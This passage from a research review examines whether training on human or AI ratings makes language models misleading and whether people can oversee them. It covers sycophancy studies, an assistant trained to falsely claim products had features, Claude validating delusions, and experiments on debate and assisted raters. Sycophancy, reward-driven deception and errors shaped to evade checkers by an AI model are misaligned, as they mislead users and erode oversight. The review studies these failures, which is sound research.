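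The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the shortened passages. Real raters often approve answers without checking the source, and a reward model that is never given the source is an extreme version of such a rater. An appendix to the original paper also lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, so a careful reader could have noticed the omission. But hiding most of the passage from the model in training removes text it needs to answer correctly, which doesn't imitate any human weakness, and the paper presented this as a standard training process.

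Even so, the critique doesn't undermine the finding that human evaluators who could consult the passage accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. The reading experiment therefore shows that training can make errors more convincing to people when the reward doesn't depend on correctness and the model can rarely answer correctly. The size of the effect in a well-built system remains unknown. The critique applies less to the programming result, but that result comes from only ten evaluators, and the rise in their individual error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

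Chandna and colleagues agree that the general risk is clear in theory, and they say the problem has already occurred in products whose makers trained on user feedback, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. But they think this experiment provides little evidence of how large the problem is when models are trained on paid annotators' feedback.

### AI judges in place of human raters

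The same problem can occur when another AI model makes the comparisons instead of a human. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a shopping assistant could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters played the customer and rated the service. When it gave its ratings straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to the customer fell below zero. The researchers scored buying nothing as 0 and buying a product without the feature the customer needed as −1, so by the end of training customers would have been better off, on average, buying nothing.

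To measure what the assistant had learned, the same group counted how often it claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted (*Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

| What the assistant knew about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before training | Claimed the product had it, after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
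| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The assistant's internal probabilities suggest that it was no less able after training to tell which products had the feature. Its claims had come to depend less on that information. The models were small and are now old, and the scenario set honesty against customer satisfaction, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. The mechanism applies more widely, because any judge, human or artificial, who must give a rating before learning the truth can reward a false promise.

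*RLHS* addressed the problem by simulating the purchase and showing the judge the outcome before asking for a rating. Satisfaction and real benefit then rose together. In a study with human participants, the assistant trained this way also led to better purchases and higher satisfaction. The simulated outcome can help without being perfectly accurate, because the assistant's words can change what a customer expects but not the outcome shown.

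Shapira and colleagues suggest that explicit rules or oversight by AI models might avoid the biases of human raters. But in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj and colleagues also gave their counterfactual pairs to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These AI judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

### Rewards that software can check

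Wen and colleagues' results for models trained on true correctness suggest that rewarding only correct results, where software can check them, removes much of the incentive to mislead. But their flawed programming reward was also an automatic check, and it was flawed because it included only two easy tests. An automatic check protects against persuasive errors only to the extent that its tests cover what matters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) adds that checkable rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality.

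A model can also give a correct answer with an explanation that is of little use to an overseer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examined models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It measured how much cutting the reasoning short changed the answer, and whether a second model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Rewarding correct answers did not reliably improve either measure, but adding both measures to the reward improved them without reducing accuracy. The second reader was a model, so the study doesn't show that people would find the reasoning easier to check.

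Better accuracy can raise the false positive rate even if no answer becomes more persuasive. Suppose a model makes 20 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and a reviewer misses 10% of the obvious errors and 70% of the subtle ones. The reviewer then misses 16 of the 40, or 40%. If training removes 15 of the obvious errors but only 5 of the subtle ones, the reviewer misses 11 of the remaining 20, or 55%, even though fewer errors get through in total. Wen and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using the same questions before and after training.

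*More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) investigates this risk in models that answer questions about images. It argues that rewarding accuracy alone can make a model more capable while leaving errors that people find harder to detect. The researchers collected data on how well people could verify particular claims, then used it to train a model both to answer correctly and to avoid hard-to-spot errors. In a blinded study, people found this model's errors easier to detect and needed less time to check them.

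## Does an agreeable assistant distort its user's judgement?

People who ask a chatbot for advice also judge it through thumbs-up buttons, return visits and subscription renewals. Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to put agreeing with or flattering its user ahead of accuracy, may affect their judgement more directly than confident wording or bold text, because it concerns their own opinions and conduct. Training on their ratings can then amplify whatever behaviour they rate highly.

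Discussions of sycophancy often merge three effects that can occur separately. An assistant's agreement may change the user's view, make the user more confident in it, or lead the user to rate the assistant more highly. For example, a manager who asks a chatbot about a plan to dismiss an employee might keep the same plan and feel surer of it, but still think the chatbot is mediocre. The worst case for oversight is a worse decision combined with a higher rating, because the user is then rewarding the assistant for a fault that their feedback should expose.

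### How often models take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 language models with human advisers. The models included GPT-5, GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model, all from 2025 or earlier. The models answered 3,027 requests for personal advice that already had a human reply, either from a professional columnist or in a popular Reddit comment. An AI judge labelled each reply according to whether it endorsed the user's actions. Among replies that took an explicit stance, 39% of the human ones endorsed the user's actions, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher.

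The models also judged 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. A third set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47% of the actions on which they took a stance.

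The paper summarises these results by saying that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, and The Decoder and other outlets repeated the phrase. The figure is in percentage points, though it sounds like a relative increase, which would raise the human rate of 39% to only about 58%. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, lists rates for individual models that average about 87% on the advice questions, more than twice the human rate. The 49 matches the average of the three results (48, 51 and 47), but the 47 is the models' own rate, with no human replies to compare it with, so the summary figure is not purely a comparison with people.

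The size of the gap also depends on which replies are counted. Most replies, both human and AI, took no explicit stance, and Cheng and colleagues left them out because human checkers could not reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality. Including them changes the result for the advice questions.

| Replies to advice questions | Explicitly endorsed the user's actions | Explicitly disapproved | Implicit or neutral |
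|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 12% | 19% | 68% |
| Average of the 11 models | 25% | 3% | 72% |

The models endorsed users' actions about twice as often as people did and, more strikingly, hardly ever told users they were wrong.

Reddit comments and newspaper columns are also an unusual standard, since a friend might be gentler than a popular comment. The human rate on the disputes is zero because of how the posts were chosen, and a new group of people would probably side with some of the posters. Cheng and colleagues report that they reach the same conclusion when they compare the models with paid online workers. After a letter to *Science* questioned the comparison, they agreed in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each.

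### Agreement about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit users had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. In one dispute, a man tells his family about his wife's pregnancy at his brother's house, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants read a reply saying either that they were in the wrong or that they were not.

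In the third experiment, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. The model had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite, and to be polite and empathic in both cases. Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. They also rated the reply and said whether they would use the model again for similar questions.

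The table gives the estimated effect of agreement compared with disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | First imagined-dispute experiment | Second imagined-dispute experiment | Real dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
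| Intention to use the model again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the agreeable model more. In the live chat, those who talked to it rated its competence about 8% higher and its integrity about 9% higher. The effects on people's views of the dispute were smaller in the live chat than in the imagined disputes, perhaps because people already had opinions about their own conflicts. In an exploratory analysis of letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

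The first experiment also varied tone, with half of the replies warm and chatty ("Hey there") and half neutral. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but the verdict did. Making a chatbot sound less friendly will therefore not necessarily make it less sycophantic. In the second experiment, participants who believed a person had written the reply trusted it more and rated it more highly than those who believed an AI had written it, but agreement changed both groups' views of the dispute by a similar amount.

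Sycophantic replies can be hard to recognise because they often sound measured. Stanford University's account of the research (Stanford, 2026) quotes a model's answer to someone who had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a "genuine desire" to understand the relationship. According to the same account, users apparently could not tell when an AI was being overly agreeable. The paper's 2025 version offers little evidence for this. When participants in the live chat wrote about their impressions, 7% of those who had talked to the agreeable model and 8% of those who had talked to the critical one described it as objective or unbiased. Few people mentioned objectivity, so the similar rates don't show that the rest failed to notice the flattery.

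A more serious limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that the experiments had no neutral condition. One model always took the user's side and the other always opposed it, so the difference in results could come from agreement making people more self-righteous, criticism making them more contrite, or both. People also rated the model that said they were right above the one that said they were wrong, but they might have liked a balanced reply just as much.

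The question about being right also combines the first two effects, because someone who moves from 4 to 6 may have changed their mind or become surer of a view they already held. In the live chat, nobody knew who had been at fault. The screening questions were deliberately about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel more justified after talking to the agreeable model.

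### Advice on 30 decisions

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a comparison with no AI, which the *Science* experiments lacked. About 1,500 Americans each made 10 decisions, drawn at random from a set of 30. The decisions included estimating a tax bill, dividing money between savings and shares, choosing how much of $3 to give a stranger, and rating support for a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. Most of the decisions had real money at stake.

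Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, they were then randomly assigned to decide alone, talk to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or talk to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Both chatbots ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It agreed and flattered more than it disagreed and criticised in all 30 tasks, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic chatbot.

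Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the average choices of people who first leaned towards a high answer, such as giving a lot, and those who first leaned towards a low one. If a chatbot reinforces first leanings, this gap should grow. They expressed choices in standard deviations to combine different tasks. Among people who decided alone, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations.

| Chatbot | Change among people leaning high | Change among people leaning low | Change in the gap |
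|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.113 | +0.103 | −0.216 |
| More sycophantic | −0.012 | +0.021 | −0.033 (not significant) |

The ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann had asked for predictions, 82% had expected the gap to grow. Making the chatbot more sycophantic eliminated nearly all of the narrowing but did not push people further apart than they would have been without AI.

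The ordinary chatbot also made participants more confident that their final choice was the best one for them, but not significantly more confident that the right answer lay in the direction they had first favoured. In tasks with a correct answer, their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations, so at least some of the added confidence had a basis.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery from a chatbot and allow for it, which would explain why arguments that mostly favour a user's leaning move the user the other way. If an adviser who usually takes your side raises several objections, those objections are informative even if the supporting points outnumber them. Only flattery beyond the expected amount would then mislead. Consistent with this explanation, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leanings than those who used it less. In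 the *Science* experiments, agreement also had a larger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective, and who therefore had less reason to discount it. But none of the researchers randomly assigned people to be frequent users or to trust the adviser, so both patterns may have other causes.

Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that current AI advice tends to improve judgement. Their accuracy results support this for tasks with a correct answer. Most of the 30 tasks had no correct answer, and in those tasks a smaller gap between people's choices doesn't mean better choices. Two people may give different amounts to a stranger because they have different values, and a chatbot that moves both towards the middle has not corrected a mistake. Convergence could even be a disadvantage among evaluators. If several consult the same assistant before judging a system, they may hear similar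 arguments and make less independent errors.

### Why the two sets of results differ

The papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest, mainly because the experiments made different comparisons. Seemingly opposite findings could both be true of the same people. As an invented example, suppose people rate their own rightness at 5.0 if they consult nobody, 4.8 after talking to an ordinary assistant and 3.8 after talking to a critical one. An experiment comparing the two assistants would find that the ordinary one raises self-righteousness by one point. An experiment comparing the ordinary assistant with no assistant would find that it lowers self-righteousness by 0.2 points.

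The studies agree where they make similar comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people stayed closer to their first leaning when the chatbot was more sycophantic, and Cheng and colleagues found that people were more convinced they were right when the model agreed with them. It is still unclear whether an ordinary assistant makes people more stubborn about a quarrel than they would be without it.

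The tasks could matter here too. Someone estimating a tax bill has all the relevant facts on the screen, and a chatbot can help by pointing out one they overlooked. Someone describing a quarrel gives only their own side, which the chatbot can't check. It can still ask how the other person might have felt, but the agreeable model in the live chat did so in fewer than 10% of its replies. People may also defend something they have already done more firmly than a choice they haven't made yet.

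Dividing the questions into moral and practical ones doesn't explain the difference. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap about as much in moral tasks as in others, and as much in subjective tasks as in those with a correct answer. But the moral tasks involved small sums and strangers, and little was at stake for anyone's self-image. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm when people's identities are involved, as in politics or conflicts between groups.

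The two groups also measured liking differently. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly lower than the ordinary one, by 0.07 points out of 5 for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, although this last difference could be due to chance. Together with the *Science* results, this suggests that people prefer agreement to condemnation but don't want ever more of it.

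Commercial models may already be near the level of sycophancy that users prefer. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, and every one gave more supporting than opposing considerations on average. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and sycophancy did not trend upward after 2024.

### Conversations that users may come to regret

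Experiments with volunteers are short and avoid dangerous subjects. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for more serious cases in 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The study looked for three ways in which a conversation might disempower someone:

- The user might form false beliefs, for instance because Claude confirms a delusion.
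- The user might hand moral judgements to Claude, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- The user might hand over personal decisions or actions, for instance by sending a message to a partner exactly as Claude wrote it.

A small Claude model first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each risk in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from model-written summaries of groups of similar conversations. More than 95% of the ratings they checked were within one level of the human label. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a rating of "moderate" would pass whether the human had chosen mild, moderate or severe.

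Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, an illustrative figure, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development. Sycophantic validation was the most common way in which Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, well ahead of invented facts. In one group of conversations, Claude answered "CONFIRMED" to elaborate claims of surveillance and persecution.

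These figures count risks. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief or taken an action they regretted were rarer, at 0.048% and 0.018% of conversations respectively. The true rates could be higher, because a user who later regrets an action may never tell Claude. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these users would have held the same beliefs without a chatbot.

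Sharma and colleagues also classified a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it isn't merely because people rate relationship advice more generously than help with code.

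Among conversations with signs of actual harm, users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave more thumbs-up than average, while those who seemed to have acted against their own values, or adopted judgements that were not their own, gave far fewer. This may be because people rate an assistant lower once they notice the harm, and a false belief is hard to notice when you hold it. The method may also explain part of the difference. The signs of a false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which satisfied users make, while the signs that users had acted against their values included expressions of regret.

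### What a rating at the time can show

A thumbs-up at the end of a conversation records whether the user was pleased. Ratings are useful because they can show that an answer missed the question or that its tone annoyed people. Users can also rate better models above more flattering ones. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated GPT-5.2 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o, a larger difference than extra sycophancy produced.

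But only one of the people in a quarrel rates the advice about it. Like the shopping assistant's simulated customer, the user rates the advice before learning how it turned out, and is unlikely to change the rating if they change their mind a month later. Most users don't rate at all, and those who do may differ from the rest. A thumbs-up also doesn't show what the same person would have thought of a more critical answer, because they never saw one.

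Return visits and renewals share some of these problems, though they may seem more objective. People come back to an assistant because it is useful, because it is pleasant or because they have come to depend on it, and a return visit doesn't show which. Neither experiment measured whether people returned. Cheng and colleagues asked participants about their intentions, while Conlon and Schwardmann let participants choose a chatbot for a later task and gave 1% of them the one they chose.

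Developers can also combine user ratings with other signals. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies and had the reward model choose the best of up to 32 answers to each. Choosing from more answers did not substantially change the share of disempowering ones, so this reward model neither showed the preference for them that appeared in the thumbs-up data nor corrected for it.

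## Can people check a model that knows more than they do?

An evaluator may have to judge an answer about surgery or contract law without being able to work out the correct answer. Methods for supervising a model that knows more than its overseer are called scalable oversight. To test these methods, researchers usually give non-experts questions with known answers and some form of help from an AI, then measure how often the non-experts catch the AI's mistakes.

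### Why people defer

Automation bias, or relying too heavily on a machine, can make people overlook evidence that the machine is wrong. A pharmacist may approve a dose because the software raised no alert, even though the patient's notes mention kidney disease. Anchoring pulls a judgement towards the first information a person receives. A manager who would have guessed 20 hours for a repair may say 35 after seeing an AI's estimate of 40. Confirmation bias leads people to favour information that fits what they already believe, so a rater who thinks an answer is right may read the pages that support it and skim the one that doesn't.

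All of these effects are likely to be stronger when the judge lacks expertise. An experienced pharmacist knows the normal dose, so a very different number stands out. A novice doesn't, and can easily adopt the model's figure as their own estimate. Deferring can also be sensible. Someone who would be right 55% of the time alone does better by accepting every answer from a model that is right 75% of the time, but then catches none of its mistakes.

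### A high score without oversight

An early experiment seemed to show that people could check a model through ordinary conversation with it. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people four-option multiple-choice questions and let them discuss the questions with a chatbot. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Others came from QuALITY, a reading test about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes to consult each story.

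| Questions | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.2% | 57.2% | 75.4% |
| QuALITY | 48.6% | 59.2% | 76.8% |

The human figures come from only four people per task, because Bowman and colleagues left out one unusually strong participant from each group. Participants said it helped to cross-examine the model, for instance by asking about each option separately.

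Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, re-examined the transcripts and found little sign that cross-examination explained the MMLU result. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. People probably talk longer about questions they find hard, so these figures don't show that conversation did harm. But Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the gain came from participants answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest.

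A rough calculation shows how well this strategy could work. Suppose participants knew 43% of the MMLU answers and guessed the others. They would score about 57% alone, as they did. If they instead accepted the model's answer whenever they didn't know, and it was right on 57.2% of those questions, they would score

43% + 57% × 0.572 ≈ 75.6%

This is almost exactly the observed score. The model may have done worse on questions that people found hard, so the match doesn't prove that participants used the strategy. But it does show that a person and a model can score higher together than either does alone, without the person catching any errors on questions they couldn't already answer.

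The strategy helps only on questions that the person can answer and the model gets wrong. These become rarer as models improve. Once a model can correctly answer every question its overseer can, the strategy amounts to accepting all of the model's answers.

The QuALITY result needs a different explanation, since nobody knew the stories in advance. Participants could check the model's answers because they had the source in front of them. They asked the model for quotations or searched the story for names it had mentioned.

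### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues chose two-answer questions that few participants could answer, about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time on its own. Half of the participants only talked to the model. They were right 69% of the time and would have done better by asking for its answer and accepting it. The other half first read AI-written arguments for both answers and were right 73% of the time, which is not significantly different from the model's score.

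*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the paper, reports that people who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer and were right more often when that answer was wrong. Oversight depends on people disagreeing with a model when it is wrong, but this finding comes from an exploratory analysis. These participants had no significant advantage overall, and their probability estimates were somewhat less accurate than the other group's.

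Participants reached the right answer 72 times when the model's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of these cases, they drew contradictions out of the model, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both. In another 20, the model supported the right answer this time.

Participants in the main study had more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each worked on 48 questions. For every question, they estimated which answer was right, saw GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without other AI systems, and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time"; its actual accuracy was 75%. Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check each answer.

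The research questions did not help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people who did not, and accepting every GPT-4 answer would have been right 75% of the time. In both groups, confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when participants saw it and rose again after they researched it, even when the answer was wrong. Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so people learned something from the research.

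Many participants treated a lack of contradiction as support. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be right. That inference is sound only if the search would probably have exposed a mistake, and a 20-minute search by a layperson often wouldn't. Experts reviewed the research questions for the 12 answers GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

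Recchia and colleagues attribute the rising confidence to confirmation bias. This is plausible, but nobody in the study researched a question without first seeing GPT-4's answer. A misleading source could have led both GPT-4 and the participants to a wrong answer, whatever the participants believed beforehand. The researchers restrict their conclusions to the simple forms of help they tested and to questions with two options. They add that the bias may be weaker with expert judges or better methods, and that their results provide little evidence about whether scalable oversight can work in general.

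### One adviser or two

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more ambitious method, debate, in 2018. Two AI models defend opposite answers and attack each other's arguments, and a judge picks the winner. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, so a judge who would never have found a flaw could still recognise it once an opponent pointed it out. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. They assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time.

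Early results were poor. Quanta Magazine describes a 2022 study in which people did no better on a hard multiple-choice test when they had AI-written arguments for different answers. In later experiments, advisers had information that the judge lacked. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), advisers could quote from a story that the judge couldn't read. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar task with AI advisers, and software marked which quotations appeared in the story.

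Two more recent studies looked at judges who start with an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with strong views about COVID-19, half of them sceptical of the scientific consensus. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments on little-known developments in science and technology, with 507 participants.

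| Experiment | Judges' accuracy after debate | Judges' accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human advisers | 84% | 74% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, AI advisers | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 70.1% (63.2% before) | 60.0% (61.4% before) |
| Carro and colleagues | 57.6% (41.3% before) | 48.8% (51.3% before) |

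Debate did better in every row except the one with the weakest debaters, 2023 models that quoted less than half as much evidence as people did. The size of the benefit is less clear. Carro and colleagues' debate judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of their improvement may just be a return towards chance.

In Rahman and colleagues' study, a single adviser arguing for a false answer changed the minds of about half of the judges who had started out right. Advisers arguing for the truth persuaded about three-quarters of the judges who had started out wrong, so the truth had some advantage even without an opponent. But judges with mainstream views who stayed wrong became about 20 points more confident, on a scale of 0 to 100, after hearing a single adviser, compared with 10 after a debate. The 2023 experiment with human advisers suggests one reason that a lone adviser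 can mislead. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of its judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured relevant evidence that an opponent would have had reason to quote.

Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of several judges. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Voting could help because these judges were more often right than wrong after reading a debate. Discussing the case afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

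Consultancy is easy to beat, though. Real assistants usually give the answer they rate most likely, and that answer is right far more than half the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which people using an oversight method had outperformed people who heard only the answer a leading model chose and its reasons.

### Does persuasive argument favour the truth?

If developers use debate to train models as well as check them, they will reward debaters for winning, and the debaters will become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues simulated this by having a debater write up to 16 versions of an argument and using another model to choose the most convincing one. With AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because the extra persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. When the judge heard from only one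 adviser, a more persuasive adviser made the verdicts less accurate.

Ordinary training on human approval resembles consultancy because no opponent argues against the model. The result therefore fits Wen and colleagues' finding that such training made a model's wrong answers harder to catch. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which also used AI judges, warns that using a weak judge's verdicts to train a model in consultancy could amplify the model's errors.

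Khan and colleagues did not test different levels of persuasiveness on people. Their method also relied on verified quotations. They point out that without verification, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to find out.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how rhetoric affects human judges. Each of 369 people read one AI-written debate about a detective story and chose between the real culprit and an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical technique: repeating early information to anchor the judge, using logical fallacies, using jargon or writing at greater length. Sometimes the truthful side used the technique, and sometimes the other side did.

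The techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant. Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side used the technique, and they chose that side less often than other participants did (48% against 63%).

The 8.6 points may overstate the effect of rhetoric in general, because Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. The wordier arguments also added a supporting reason, so they differed in substance as well as style. Only one side used a technique in each debate, and the advantages might cancel out if both did.

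The order of speaking may matter more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so the gap may reflect some stories being harder to solve than others.

### Help that leaves room to disagree

An AI assistant can give a rater evidence, reasoning, a verdict or some combination of these. Raters seem less likely to correct the assistant's mistakes when it supplies more of the conclusion.

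*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks such as checking facts, spotting lies and recognising unsafe plans by AI agents. Unassisted groups of three were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Some of their errors were on different items, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78% of the time.

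Two kinds of assistance removed much of this advantage. In one, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short justification. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about.

| Raters' accuracy | Unassisted | With Sonnet's possible answers | With Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
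| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed because raters did better on the items that the model got right. But the items it got wrong matter most to an overseer. On detailed unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's.

Offering alternatives was not enough to keep raters independent. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but the right one was also listed, raters seldom picked the right one, even though the list was in random order and didn't mark Sonnet's top answer. In such cases in the lie-detection task, only 11% of raters' choices from the list were correct. Gemini's method was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but it filled in 96% of the smaller questions in one set of questions about different cultures. Shi and colleagues describe their comparisons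 as observational, so other differences between the assisted and unassisted conditions may explain part of the decline.

A Google DeepMind experiment found a form of help that avoided this problem, at least for a time. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check sentences from Gemini's answers with help from an AI fact-checker. They call the general aim amplified oversight, which means using AI to extend people's ability to supervise AI. Separate groups of raters saw different parts of the fact-checker's work, and the main comparison covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence.

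Raters who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict along with the evidence were right about 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but they did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Adding the fact-checker's confidence score did not fix this. Raters who saw only search results and quotations from websites did better than unassisted raters when the hidden verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Showing raters two opposing cases, in a kind of one-round debate, neither helped nor harmed their accuracy.

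Recchia and colleagues' freelancers could also look for evidence, but they did so after recording their own estimate and then seeing GPT-4's conclusion. Seeing that conclusion before doing their research may be why the research strengthened their trust in wrong answers. The tasks were also very different, since comparing a sentence with a quotation is easier than settling a point of contract law.

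The value of evidence depends on the rater's skill too. By a later round of the DeepMind experiment, the same pool of raters had more practice, and their unassisted accuracy across all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer significantly improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone.

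Jain and colleagues got their best result by accepting the fact-checker's verdict when it was confident and using the majority verdict of raters with evidence for the other 280 sentences. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. But the published percentages imply that about 125 of the fact-checker's roughly 236 errors were among its confident verdicts, which no person would review under this arrangement.

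## What happens to supervision when AI agents ask little of the people in charge?

The raters in those experiments saw one question at a time and knew their job was to check the answer. Someone who supervises an AI agent usually wants to get work done and checks the agent along the way. Designers try to keep that checking from becoming a burden. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* states that low-risk everyday actions by the company's coding agent should be "frictionless" and higher-risk ones should stop for review. If a person does the reviewing, this approach depends on that person still paying attention when the agent stops.

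### Frictionless design

Frictionless design removes pauses, choices and effort between a request and an accepted result. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) argues that popular chatbots are built this way and that it weakens their users' judgement.

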